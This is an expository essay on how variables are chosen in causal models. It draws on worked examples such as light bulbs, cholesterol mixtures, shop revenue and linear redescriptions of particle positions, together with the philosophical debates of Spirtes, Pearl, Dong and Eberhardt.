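# Where causal variables come from: causal feature learning and abstraction maps between causal models

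## What does a causal model take for granted?

A causal model describes mathematically how the parts of a system influence one another. Epidemiologists use such models to work out whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and economists use them to predict how a tax will affect employment. The approach goes back to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s. Its present form owes most to two books, one by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and one by the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines.

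Every causal model starts from a list of variables. A variable is anything that can take different values, such as whether a patient smokes, the price of bread, or the brightness of one pixel in a photograph. Most of the theory explains how to find out which of the listed variables influence which, and much less of it deals with how to choose the list. A poor list can spoil every later step, and it is often unclear what makes a list poor.

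### Equations, graphs and interventions

A structural causal model (SCM) consists of a set of variables and, for each one, an equation that gives its value from other variables and from outside factors, called exogenous variables. Usually it also includes a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which represent everything the modeller leaves unexplained. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, use the example of a forest fire started by lightning or an arsonist's match. Whatever caused the lightning or motivated the arsonist is left outside the model.

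A gas grill, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), shows the machinery at work:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob ranges from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the other inputs are 0 or 1. If the knob is at 3 and the other inputs are 1, the flame is high and the meat is well done. The equations work in only one direction, like assignments in a computer program, so cooking the meat some other way does not light the grill.

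The model's graph has an arrow from one variable to another whenever the first appears in the second's equation. Gas level and Igniter therefore have arrows to Flame. Gas knob has no arrow to Flame because it affects the flame only through the gas level. An arrow represents a direct cause, and whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If Gas level were removed, the knob would become a direct cause of the flame.

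An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. To carry out do(Flame = 1), someone might pour kerosene into the grill and light it. The gas level stays at 3, since nothing upstream of the flame has changed, and the meat comes out rare. This assumes that one equation can change without disturbing the rest. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, note the objection that in many real systems no physically possible action targets only one mechanism.

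### Two light bulbs and a window

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) gives a causal model small enough to solve by hand. A room has two light bulbs and a window. B1 and B2 are 1 when the respective bulb is lit, and L is 1 when there is light in the room. Three outside factors, E1, E2 and E3, are independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. E3 represents the window. The equations are B1 = E1, B2 = E2 and L = OR(B1, B2, E3), where OR gives 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1.

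The room is dark only when all three coins come up 0, which happens one time in eight, so the chance of light is 7/8. Removing the first bulb, written do(B1 = 0), leaves two coins that could still produce light, so the chance falls to 3/4. With both bulbs removed, only the window remains, and the chance is 1/2.

Seeing that the first bulb is unlit, without touching it, also gives a 3/4 chance of light. Seeing and doing agree here because nothing in the model influences both B1 and L by a separate route. They come apart when one asks about the bulb on the strength of the light:

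| What happens to L | Chance that the first bulb is lit |
|---|---|
| Nothing seen or done | 1/2 |
| Someone sees that the room is dark | 0 |
| Someone sees that the room is light | 4/7 |
| do(L = 0) or do(L = 1) | 1/2 |

Seeing that the room is dark is conclusive evidence that the bulb is off, but forcing the room to be dark by some outside means gives no evidence about the bulb, because the intervention cuts the arrows into L, the variable for the room's light.

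That last row goes beyond the model as Rubenstein and colleagues set it up. They require the model to be right about only four interventions: do nothing, remove either bulb, or remove both. In their story, nobody can reach the light switch and the room has no curtains. The equations still give an answer for do(L = 0), but it need not match anything in the room. So the modeller has chosen the allowed interventions as well as the variables.

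The third assumption, which people usually make without noticing, is about which real-world actions count as which interventions. The single operation do(B1 = 0) could correspond to flipping a switch or unscrewing a bulb. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025) show in *What is causal about causal models and representations?* how a careless choice leaves the model with no testable content. Suppose A and B are jointly normal with mean 0, variances 1 and 2, and covariance 1. Sofia thinks A causes B, so she predicts that do(B = 5) will leave the distribution of A unchanged. Omar does something that fixes B at 5, but A ends up fixed at 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A too, and she accepts only a later attempt in which A keeps its original distribution.

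A rival who thinks that B causes A can reason the same way. Under that model, do(B = 5) should give A a mean of 2.5 and a variance of 1/2, so the rival would reject the attempt Sofia accepted as a failed intervention. If an action counts as the intervention only when the result fits the model, no experiment can refute any model that fits the passively collected data. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that four individually reasonable requirements on the link between actions and interventions together imply this circular reading for every action that changes the distribution. Anyone who wants a refutable model has to give up one of the requirements. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that scientists mostly do so tacitly, through experimental protocols and background knowledge.

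### From data to a graph

Experiments are often expensive or unethical, so many researchers try to recover the graph from observations alone. This requires assumptions about how the graph's arrows relate to probabilities, and two are standard.

Under the causal Markov condition, a variable is independent, given its direct causes, of everything that is not its effect, provided the model leaves out no common cause. In the grill example, the knob's position adds no information about how the meat turns out once we know the flame and whether the meat is on. In the bulb example, B1 has no causes in the model and B2 is not one of its effects, so the condition implies that the two are independent, which they are. The condition is a theorem for any SCM without loops whose outside factors are independent of one another.

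Faithfulness is the converse assumption that the only independencies in the data are those the causal graph implies. It can fail when two influences cancel. Suppose each unit of A raises B by 2 units and directly lowers C by 6, while each unit of B raises C by 3. The effect of A on C through B is then +6, which cancels the direct effect, so A and C are independent even though A affects C by both routes. An algorithm that relies on faithfulness will return a graph in which A and C both cause B and are otherwise unconnected. This graph omits the arrow from A to C and reverses the one from B to C.

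The usual defence of faithfulness is that the cancellation must be exact. In linear models, the coefficients that produce it form a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn coefficients would almost never cancel. But real coefficients need not be random. Some violations can be detected because no graph fits the data faithfully, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, but this one cannot, since the wrong graph fits perfectly. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, regard faithfulness as untestable and find a rival assumption, stated in terms of correlations, equally justified. They think faithfulness has stayed central by convention.

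Even if both assumptions hold, observations may not determine the graph. If X and Z are dependent but become independent once Y is known, the arrows may run from X through Y to Z, from Z through Y to X, or from Y to both.

### Who chose the columns?

A causal discovery algorithm infers a graph from a table of data, in which each row is a case (a patient, a country, a day) and each column is a variable. Someone chose the columns before the algorithm ran. Spirtes, who helped to invent these methods, remarks in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference* that they do not generally address that choice. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, complains that the whole causal modeling framework has no procedure for checking whether the variables suit the job. Kugler and colleagues point out that the Markov condition follows once one accepts that the chosen variables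 admit a structural causal model (SCM) at all, so the real assumption is that they do.

In medicine and economics, the choice of variables can be easy to overlook because experts long ago settled on quantities such as biomarkers and GDP. Lange and Kording contrast this with learning from video or other raw sensory data, where nobody has chosen the variables beforehand. Brain research falls between these cases. According to *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020), a causal model with one variable for each of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons is unlikely to be useful. Researchers who use brain scans therefore group thousands of tiny regions into larger ones, and Spirtes asks whether these groupings are right or mix regions that do different things.

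The difficulty is that any function of the columns is also a variable. Suppose we toss three fair coins that don't influence one another, and let U be the number of heads among the first two and W the number among the last two. If U and W were independent, both would equal 2 one time in sixteen, but this happens one time in eight. A table with only these two columns shows a dependence, and under the Markov condition we would look for a cause behind it. But the coins don't influence one another, and U and W are dependent only because both counts include the middle coin.

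Coarse categories cause a similar problem. A child's age influences both height and vocabulary. Suppose neither of those influences the other. Then among children of exactly the same age, height carries no information about vocabulary. But if age is recorded only as "under ten" or "ten and over", the taller children in each group tend to be the older ones, so height predicts vocabulary within the group, and an algorithm that assumes no hidden causes will draw an arrow between them.

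In both cases every entry in the table is accurate, but the graph is wrong because of which variables the columns represent. Variables that keep all the information can also cause problems. Spirtes shows that a system whose graph is a single arrow can acquire a loop when it is redescribed using weighted sums of its two variables. Woodward (2016), in *The problem of variable choice*, concludes more generally that many inference procedures will find different causal relations in the same system, depending on which variables the researcher uses.

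### Parts are not causes

The middle coin is part of both counts but does not cause them. This distinction matters whenever one variable is a function of others. A micro-variable is a variable of the detailed model, and a macro-variable is a function of one or more micro-variables. In an image, the micro-variables might be the pixel values, and a macro-variable might be the average brightness or whether the picture contains a vertical bar. A low-level description consists of the micro-variables, their possible values, and the allowed interventions on them, and it is the starting point for building macro-variables.

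Pixels constitute the brightness of an image rather than cause it. Spirtes separates the two relations because, in his framework, causes come before their effects, whereas a function of some variables is fully determined by them at the same instant. Nobody can set the function independently of the variables. One cannot darken a photograph while holding every pixel fixed, so no experiment could measure the "effect" of the pixels on the brightness.

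Macro-variables can still be causes. The marks on a road sign make up the word STOP, and the word causes the driver to brake. An ideal intervention on a variable must affect the outcome only through that variable, which is a problem for a graph that contains both the marks and the word, because every change to the word also changes the marks. Dong notes that the standard definition of an ideal intervention assumes variables have no such logical or ontological ties, and that it needs revision when a model includes variables that do.

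The best-understood case is in physics, where temperature and pressure summarise the motion of the around 10^22 molecules in a litre of gas. Statistical physics explains why this summary works. Rubenstein and colleagues observe that researchers in other fields often rely on aggregate measurements with little theory to justify them. Some aggregates have proved to be poor choices, such as total cholesterol, which adds together two kinds of cholesterol with opposite effects on heart disease.

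Halpern and Hitchcock hold that the choice of variables is partly subjective and that there need be no objectively right set, but that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations among them are correct. A traffic engineer may attribute a car crash to the road design and a sociologist may attribute it to the pub near the highway, and the two need not disagree about any equation. The choice is not arbitrary, though, since a lawyer who blames the brakes must be able to defend the model in court. Woodward makes the stronger assumption that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis.

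A system may have variables of its own, which a good enough method would find from any reasonable set of measurements. Or a method may be able to pick out the right macro-variables only after someone has supplied the micro-variables and the allowed interventions. In that case, someone still has to choose the starting description, and the macro-variables are right only relative to that choice.

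## What goes wrong when a variable can be set in more than one way?

Setting a person's total cholesterol to a given level can have different effects on heart disease, depending on how it is done. The total is the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which causes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which helps to prevent it, and very different mixtures of the two give the same total. Whoever sets the total also sets LDL and HDL, perhaps without knowing that they exist. Total cholesterol can still look like a sound choice of variable, because a blood test measures it, it varies from person to person, and diets and drugs change it.

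A manipulation is ambiguous when it sets a variable to a value that several underlying states can produce, and those states have different effects. *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (Spirtes and Scheines, 2004) illustrates this with a small model of heart disease that uses made-up probabilities.

### One total, two outcomes

In the model, HDL is high in 20% of people and LDL is high in 40%, and the two are independent. Total cholesterol is low when both are low, high when both are high, and medium otherwise.

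| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of people | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 48% | 0.4 |
| high | low | medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| low | high | medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| high | high | high | 8% | 0.3 |

Suppose a doctor wants to know how setting a patient's total cholesterol to medium would affect the chance of heart disease. One treatment that does this leaves the patient with high HDL and low LDL, and the chance of heart disease is 0.1. Another leaves the patient with low HDL and high LDL, and the chance is 0.8.

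Observational data don't help her. The rate of heart disease is about 0.48 in the whole population. It is about 0.61 among people with medium total cholesterol, because 32 of every 44 of them have the harmful mixture. Neither figure is close to the rate either treatment would produce. The 0.61 is an average weighted by how common the two mixtures are. If a change in the national diet made high HDL more common, the average would fall, even though each mixture would still have the same effect on the heart.

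The usual remedy for misleading observational data is a randomised trial. Randomisation makes the groups alike at the start, but it doesn't vary how the treatment changes cholesterol. Suppose one trial compares patients with low total cholesterol, whose chance of heart disease is 0.4, with patients whose total a drug has raised to medium by increasing HDL. The treated group's chance is 0.1. A second trial uses a drug that increases LDL instead, and the treated group's chance is 0.8. Each team could repeat its own result without discovering the problem. The problem would appear only when someone tried a different drug, and it would look like a failure to replicate. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that hidden ambiguity may explain some disagreements between observational and experimental studies, and some failures to replicate experiments in medicine and psychology.

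Spirtes and Scheines consider four answers to the doctor's question. She could report every possible outcome, which here means 0.1 or 0.8. She could assign prior probabilities to the two mixtures and average over them, which would give 0.45 if she thought them equally likely. She could say "can't tell". Or she could give one of the possible figures, such as 0.1, without mentioning the other. Spirtes and Scheines call this last answer misleading, and it is the one a randomised trial produces.

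### What can an algorithm still infer?

Spirtes and Scheines next ask what a causal discovery algorithm could learn from data that records total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases, but not HDL or LDL. HDL causes Disease 1 and LDL causes Disease 2. The algorithm may assume the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, but must allow for hidden common causes. With four variables, there are twelve questions about what manipulating one would do to another.

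If the algorithm assumes that no manipulation is ambiguous, it returns "no effect" for six questions and "can't tell" for the other six. One "no effect" answer is for the effect of total cholesterol on Disease 1. Total cholesterol is associated with both Disease 1 and Disease 2, but the diseases are independent of each other. If total cholesterol caused Disease 1, the two diseases should be associated. The inference is valid given the assumptions, but the answer is wrong, because raising total cholesterol by raising HDL increases the chance of Disease 1 from 0.2 to 0.9.

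Once the algorithm allows for ambiguous manipulations, it returns "can't tell" for ten of the twelve questions. Its only firm conclusions are that Disease 1 does not affect Disease 2 and that Disease 2 does not affect Disease 1.

The second example changes only the chances of heart disease, which are now 0.1 for a low total, 0.3 for a medium one and 0.8 for a high one, whatever the mixture. The effect on heart disease is therefore determinate, but the effect on Disease 1 is still ambiguous because it depends on HDL alone. So the same variable can be a good choice of cause for one outcome and a bad one for another. An algorithm that allows for ambiguity returns "can't tell" for six questions instead of ten, and it correctly predicts the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease from the observed rates.

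But the usual faithfulness assumption rules out this second example. The graph has arrows from HDL and LDL to heart disease, and those arrows don't imply that HDL is irrelevant once the total is known. HDL becomes irrelevant only because the two mixtures that make up a medium total both happen to give 0.3. Under faithfulness, then, the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease can never be determinate.

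That conclusion is too strong. An exact coincidence is suspicious when two unrelated influences cancel, but here it could arise simply because the disease depends only on the total. Spirtes and Scheines therefore weaken faithfulness to allow for such cases.

In both examples, the existing algorithms' output is still correct if read a little more cautiously, but this does not solve the problem in general. If Disease 1 and Disease 2 are dependent, and become independent given some other measured variable, no simple reinterpretation of the output is both reliable and informative. In every case of this kind that Spirtes and Scheines had examined, the data contained a warning sign, so the algorithm could at least output "can't tell", but they had no general condition for when such a sign would be present.

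### When the direction depends on the experimenter

In the cholesterol model, the size and even the sign of cholesterol's effect on the heart depend on the treatment, but the direction of causation does not. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives an example in which the direction is ambiguous too.

The micro-variable X1 causes Y1, with Y1 = X1, and the micro-variable Y2 causes X2, with X2 = Y2. The macro-variables are the average of X1 and X2 and the average of Y1 and Y2. Without interventions, the two averages are always equal, since each is half of X1 + Y2.

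Now suppose someone raises the average of X by 1. If she adds 2 to X1, Y1 also rises by 2 and the average of Y rises by 1. If she adds 2 to X2 instead, the average of Y does not change, because X2 has no effects. If she adds 3 to X1 and subtracts 1 from X2, the average of Y rises by 1.5. With a suitable combination, she can raise or lower the average of Y by any amount while still raising the average of X by 1.

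An experimenter who can change only X1 and Y1 will conclude that the average of X causes the average of Y. One who can change only X2 and Y2 will conclude the opposite, because adding 2 to Y2 raises the average of X, while adding 2 to X2 does not change the average of Y. Since neither has made a mistake, Janzing and Garrido Mejia infer that the direction of causation between the averages depends on the available actions as well as on the system. They propose defining that direction by a set of elementary actions.

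They think ordinary causal talk is full of variables like these. Persuading someone not to run the dishwasher at six o'clock lowers the household's electricity use in that hour. Use rises later in the evening if the person starts the machine at nine, but not if they wash the dishes by hand. A strict speed limit and a new bus service can both reduce traffic on a road, but the speed limit sends drivers onto other roads and the bus service does not.

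The hours in a day pose a similar problem. Work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24, so nobody can exercise for an extra hour without giving up an hour of something else. The effect of an extra hour of exercise on health therefore depends on whether the hour comes out of sleep or work.

### Confounding that comes and goes

A causal relation is confounded when something else, such as a hidden common cause, makes the observed association differ from the effect of an intervention. Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) show in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding* that whether a relation between macro-variables is confounded can depend on how someone carries out the intervention, not just on the system itself.

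They imagine two identical shops that each sell two products at different prices. Sales of the two products are independent. The owners want to know how total revenue depends on the total number of items sold. Suppose, for example, that one product costs €1 and the other €5, and that sales of both vary by the same amount from day to day. In either shop's records, each extra item sold then goes with an extra €3 of revenue on average.

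The owner of shop A sets the total number of items sold by reproducing the mixture of products that normally goes with that total. He finds that an extra item brings in €3, as in the records, and concludes that there is no confounding. The owner of shop B lets the cheap product sell as usual and adjusts the advertising for the expensive one until the total reaches its target. Every extra item is a €5 item, so she finds an effect of €5. Because this differs from the €3 in the records, the relation between sales and revenue is confounded under the usual definition. But the two shops are exactly alike, and nothing in the example affects both sales and revenue from outside.

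Setting a variable in a particular way can also hide real confounding. Suppose that every customer who buys a discounted item also buys one at full price. Promotions then act as a confounder because they raise both the number of full-price items sold and the revenue from discounted ones. If the products' full prices differ enough, the owner can choose a mixture of full-price sales for which the experiment matches the records exactly, so the confounding seems to disappear. If all the full prices are the same, the mixture does not affect revenue, and the owner cannot hide the confounding.

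Zhu and colleagues conclude that an intervention on a macro-variable is incomplete until someone specifies a probability distribution over the micro-states that will realise it. They single out as natural the distribution found among cases where the macro-variable has the chosen value without any intervention, which is the one Shop A's owner used. If there is no confounding between the micro-variables, this choice guarantees that the observed relation between the macro-variables is also the causal one. In the cholesterol model, it would mean giving 27% of patients the protective mixture and 73% the harmful one, which no doctor would choose to do. Their rate of heart disease would be 0.61, the same as the observed rate.

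The natural distribution also changes whenever the population does, and it could be expensive for a retailer with thousands of products to reproduce. These problems don't arise in equilibrium thermodynamics, where the molecules of a gas have the same distribution of states whether someone observes the volume and pressure or sets them. But in the shops, a model containing only the two totals fails the consistency test of Rubenstein and colleagues unless both prices are equal.

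### An extra year of school

Researchers who cannot run an experiment often look for an instrument, a variable that changes the treatment and affects the outcome in no other way. In a well-known 1991 study, the economists Joshua Angrist and Alan Krueger used people's quarter of birth as an instrument to estimate the effect of education on wages.

Years of education, like total cholesterol, are a sum. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026) ask what an estimate of such a sum's effect measures when the parts have different effects and nobody has recorded them. In one of their simulations, the treatment has two components. A unit of the first raises the outcome by 1, a unit of the second raises it by 2, and the instrument moves both equally. The standard method gives an effect of 1.5 per unit of treatment. But a policy that adds one unit of treatment has an effect of 1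 or 2, depending on which component it adds. A policy that adds two units of the first component and removes one of the second also raises the total by one unit, but has no effect on the outcome.

Tsao and colleagues prove that in linear models the estimate matches the effect of a policy only under restrictive conditions. The simplest is that every component has the same effect per unit of the total, so it doesn't matter how the total is raised. For education, this would mean that extra time in kindergarten raises later wages exactly as much as extra time in high school. Alternatively, the policy might change the components in the same proportions as the instrument does. They consider this contrived, since a policymaker would need either remarkable luck or detailed knowledge of unmeasured components.

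Researchers who have two instruments can partly check whether all components have the same effect. If the effects are the same, both instruments should give the same estimate. But the estimates will also agree if both instruments move the components in the same proportions, and in the simulations a strict version of the test rarely detected a problem when even one instrument was weak. With a single instrument and normally distributed variables, no such check is possible because the data look exactly like data from a treatment with no components and an instrument that affects the outcome directly. Anyone who relies on the estimate therefore has to argue, on grounds other than the data, that the treatment is not a sum of components with different effects.

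### Does obesity shorten life?

Epidemiologists have argued about the same problem under the name "well-defined interventions". In 1986 the statistician Donald Rubin required, as a condition of estimating a treatment's effect, that the outcome be the same whatever mechanism assigns the treatment. In 2009 the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele stated this requirement as a separate assumption, "treatment variation irrelevance". In 2013 he and Miguel Hernán considered treatments that come in several versions with different effects. According to Tsao and colleagues, one of their proposals was to define the effect relative to a known distribution over the versions, much as Zhu and colleagues do for shops.

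Hernán and Sarah Taubman had applied the stricter requirement to obesity in 2008. People can reach a body mass index (BMI) of 20 by exercising or by eating less, and their mortality may differ depending on which they did. An observational study does not record how each person reached that BMI. Hernán and Taubman concluded that the outcome a person would have had at a BMI of 20 was "too vague a concept" to support a causal claim. They recommended that research meant to guide policy should study behaviour such as diet and exercise instead.

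Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, reply that exercise is just as vague. An hour of it might be running, cycling or boxing, with different effects on mortality. Even running could be specified further, as sprinting, and then as sprinting 100 metres rather than 200. On the strict view, nobody could ask a well-defined question about any of these without first answering endless questions about how to specify it.

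Their reply shows that one can always demand more precision, but not that precision never matters. Their example of high blood pressure suggests where one can stop. High blood pressure has several causes, and drugs lower it by several mechanisms, yet by and large patients benefit whichever drug they take. This is roughly the situation in Spirtes and Scheines's second example, where both mixtures gave 0.3. Doctors could not have known in advance that patients would benefit across the different drugs, and they found this out by using the vague variable.

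Judea Pearl rejects the requirement for another reason. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* (2018), he argues that do(obesity = x) refers to a hypothetical minimal change, rather than to diet or exercise. This change sets obesity to x and otherwise affects only what responds to obesity. Nobody can change the pressure in a tyre without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air, but the pressure still has a definite effect on how bumpy the ride is. Similarly, researchers may vary cigarette advertising to learn about the effect of smoking, because that effect is more stable across cultures than people's response to advertisements.

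Pearl's argument works when there is a single minimal change to make. With total cholesterol there are two, raising HDL and raising LDL, and even an experimenter with unlimited powers would have to choose between them. Pearl himself says that a partly specified action, such as painting a wall red or blue, leads to a range of outcomes unless one adds further assumptions. "Set total cholesterol to medium" is such an action. He also grants that BMI is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which he would ideally describe by a list of many factors. His defence therefore applies to the full list and leaves open whether BMI on its own has a determinate effect.

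Dong separates two reasons why studies of the same variable may disagree. Sometimes the variable combines things with different effects, as total cholesterol combines LDL and HDL. At other times the variable is fine but the intervention is "ham-handed", meaning that it affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable. Exercise, for example, may lower mortality in ways that have nothing to do with weight. Researchers can try to correct for this, perhaps by estimating how exercise affects mortality among people whose weight stays the same and subtracting that effect. No such correction exists for total cholesterol, because holding HDL fixed turns the experiment into one on LDL rather than total cholesterol.

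Hernán and Taubman's evidence is that different ways of losing weight have different results. Dong points out that this could happen for either reason. Which one is right depends on whether excess fat tissue damages health in much the same way however a person acquired it, and physiologists are still studying this.

Dong considers race a harder case and thinks Pearl is too quick to treat it like a biological trait. People disagree about whether changing someone's race would mean changing genes, upbringing or ancestry. Learning more physiology would not settle this, because the disagreement is about what race is. Dong recommends avoiding race as a causal variable by default.

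Dong accepts that researchers may sometimes use coarse variables instead of the finest ones available. Coarse variables are easier to measure and cover more cases, and restricting the cases is sometimes enough to make them usable. For example, ecologists have found that ecosystems with more species tend to be more stable, but two equally diverse habitats can differ in stability because their species interact differently. Among habitats with similar interactions, diversity may still count as a well-defined cause.

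Someone forecasting a country's mortality over the next few decades may get better predictions from obesity and high blood pressure than from a long list of habits. Such a forecast depends on people continuing to gain and lose weight in roughly the same ways. If a new drug changes how they lose it, the old association between weight and mortality may no longer hold.

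## Can two different sets of variables describe the same system equally well?

A blood test that reports only total cholesterol doesn't show how much is LDL and how much is HDL. If the test also reported the difference between LDL and HDL, you could calculate both amounts from the total and the difference. Few cardiologists would say that the total and the difference cause heart disease, but it is surprisingly hard to explain why they are worse causal variables than LDL and HDL.

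Spirtes asks what happens to causal inference when we replace a set of variables with another that carries exactly the same information. Some replacements are harmless, such as recording height in feet instead of inches. Others mix the variables. For example, we could replace height and weight with their sum and difference, and still translate every statement about the old pair into one about the new pair.

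### Two particles, two descriptions

In Spirtes's example, each unit in a population is a pair of particles on a line, at positions P1 and P2. The positions are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A particle stays where it is unless something outside the system moves it, so its position depends only on its own earlier position. The causal graph is two separate chains, one for each particle.

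Spirtes then describes the same pair with two other variables:

- Q1 = 2 × P1 + P2
- Q2 = P1 + 2 × P2

If the particles are at 2 and 3, Q1 is 7 and Q2 is 8. We can also translate back, since P1 = (2 × Q1 − Q2)/3 and P2 = (2 × Q2 − Q1)/3. Q1 and Q2 stay constant as long as the particles do, so their graph also consists of two separate chains. But P1 and P2 are independent, whereas Q1 and Q2 have a correlation of 0.8 because each particle contributes to both.

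Suppose someone moves particle 1 from 2 to 0 and leaves particle 2 at 3. This changes one variable in the first description but both in the second, where Q1 falls from 7 to 3 and Q2 from 8 to 6. If they instead lower Q1 from 7 to 4 and leave Q2 at 8, this changes one variable in the second description, but it moves particle 1 from 2 to 0 and particle 2 from 3 to 4.

Spirtes counts an action as a manipulation of a variable only if it leaves every other variable in the set unchanged, so whether an action manipulates one variable alone depends on which other variables are in the set. Suppose a patient has 50 units of HDL cholesterol and 150 of LDL, and a doctor wants to lower the total from 200 to 160 without changing the other variable in the set. If the other variable is HDL, the doctor has to lower LDL to 110, but if it is LDL, the doctor has to lower HDL to 10.

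| Other variable in the set | HDL afterwards | LDL afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| HDL | 50 | 110 |
| LDL minus HDL | 30 | 130 |
| LDL divided by HDL | 40 | 120 |

Each of the three actions lowers total cholesterol while holding fixed the other variable in its set, and they would have different effects on the heart. Adding a second variable removes the ambiguity in "set total cholesterol to 160", but the result depends on which variable one adds.

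Spirtes has another example where intuition can't pick out the real variables, even if it seems to favor HDL and LDL here. Two independent variables, A and B, are each 0 or 1, and M indicates whether they match. M and A together describe the system completely, and so do M and B. Changing M alone means flipping B if the other variable in the set is A, and flipping A if it is B. Someone who records only M has no reason to prefer either action.

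### Which assumptions survive the translation?

The equations translate between the two descriptions, but the causal Markov condition holds only for the P description. It fails for the Q description because Q1 and Q2 are correlated even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause. P1 and P2 make up Q1 and Q2 rather than causing them, just as pixels make up the brightness of an image, and the system contains nothing else that could be a common cause.

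Spirtes argues against restricting the condition to variables that are not logically related as a way to save it. Q1 can take any value whatever the value of Q2, so the two are no more logically related to each other than P1 and P2 are. Each pair is logically related to the other pair, but if that made Q1 and Q2 logically related to each other, it would also make P1 and P2 logically related to each other.

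He amends the condition instead. Researchers already draw a double-headed arrow between two variables when outside factors make them correlated, and usually take it to stand for a hidden common cause. Spirtes also allows it to stand for a correlation produced by translating the system into different variables. For linear models with normally distributed variables, he proves that if a system satisfies the Markov condition, every translation of it satisfies the amended version.

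Under the amended condition, a correlation between A and B no longer implies a causal connection, such as A causing B or a common cause of both. Spirtes concludes that the condition has no empirical content for linear models with normal variables, where infinitely many translations satisfy it. It still has some for variables with only two values, because there are only a few ways to mix two such variables into two others, and these can produce only certain associations.

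Faithfulness remains useful because a missing association still suggests that there is no causal connection. But translation can violate it. Suppose A and B are independent given C and D, and we replace C and D with two mixtures of them, E and F. Knowing E and F amounts to knowing C and D, so A and B are also independent given E and F. But the translated graph can contain a path that, under faithfulness, implies they are dependent. Spirtes shows that this example violates the standard form of faithfulness but not a weaker form, which says that variables joined by an arrow never become independent. He suspects that other translations violate the weaker form too.

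A poor choice of variables can also make the search for a graph harder, even when it loses no information. Redescribing two variables joined by a single arrow can create a loop and make the noise terms correlated. Both happen if B = 3 × A + noise and someone replaces A and B with 2 × A + B and A + 2 × B. The simplest discovery algorithms allow neither loops nor correlated noise. Slower and less informative algorithms could handle one or the other, but when Spirtes wrote, nobody knew of one that was provably reliable with both.

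### Sums and differences

Data can sometimes help to choose between descriptions. For example, let X1 and X2 be independent, and let S = X1 + X2 and D = X1 − X2. FM stations broadcast stereo sound as the sum and difference of the left and right channels, and the receiver recovers the two channels from them.

The covariance of S and D is the variance of X1 minus the variance of X2, so S and D are uncorrelated if the variances are equal. If X1 and X2 are also normally distributed, S and D are independent. Either pair then gives a table with two independent, normally distributed columns, so the data do not favour either description.

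If X1 has variance 1 and X2 has variance 4, S and D have a correlation of −0.6. The S and D description contains no arrow or common cause to explain this correlation, while X1 and X2 are uncorrelated, so their description needs neither. This counts against S and D, but it doesn't single out X1 and X2, because 2 × X1 + X2 and 2 × X1 − X2 are also uncorrelated. If X1 and X2 are normal, this pair fits the data as well as the original, and there are infinitely many such pairs.

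Data are more useful for choosing between the two sets of variables when the variables are not normal. Suppose X1 and X2 are two independent fair coins with values 0 or 1. Their sum S and difference D are uncorrelated but not independent, since D is 0 when S is 0 or 2, and 1 or −1 when S is 1. The sum and difference of independent variables are themselves independent only if the variables are normally distributed. This fits Spirtes's finding that a linear system with non-normal variables has one set that satisfies the original Markov condition, whereas a normal one has infinitely many.

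Causal structure can also make one description simpler. Let S = X1 + X2 and D = X1 − X2. If an outcome is Y = X1 + noise, a graph over X1 and X2 needs one arrow into Y, while a graph over S and D needs two, because X1 is half the sum of S and D. If instead Y = S + noise, the graph over S and D needs one arrow and the graph over X1 and X2 needs two. Counting arrows therefore doesn't always favour the more familiar variables.

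### Green, grue and causal variables

Redescriptions like these resemble a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's 1955 book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. Given a future date, say the start of 2050, an object is "grue" if someone observes it before then and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore seems to support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally, although they make different predictions about emeralds that people first observe in 2050 or later.

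One objection is that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that which definitions mention a date depends on the words one starts with. Let "bleen" apply to blue things observed before 2050 and to green things otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would define "green" as "grue if observed before 2050, and bleen otherwise", which also mentions a date. Goodman thought we prefer "green" because people have used it successfully in past predictions.

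*Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) applies the green and grue comparison to Spirtes's result. Q1 and Q2 look artificial because their definitions mix two positions, but someone who started with Q1 and Q2 would have to define each position as a mixture of them. The analogy is imperfect because the green and grue hypotheses disagree about future emeralds, while the P and Q descriptions agree about every observation and every action, as long as one translates the action too. The P and Q descriptions lead to different expectations only if one adds an assumption about the chosen variables, such as that two correlated variables must be causally connected.

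Eberhardt extends the result from Spirtes's examples to linear SCMs in general. Such a model has the form x = Bx + e, where x lists the variables, B contains the direct effects and e lists the noise terms. If T is any invertible matrix, meaning that it mixes the variables in a way that one can undo, then y = Tx satisfies y = (TBT⁻¹)y + Te, which is another linear model. TBT⁻¹ has the same eigenvalues as B, and these determine whether the system settles down, so the new model settles whenever the old one does. If a variable appears in its own equation, one can solve that equation for the variable.

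This covers models in which the noise stays constant while the system settles. Eberhardt says he does not know whether the same holds for models in which new noise arrives at every step.

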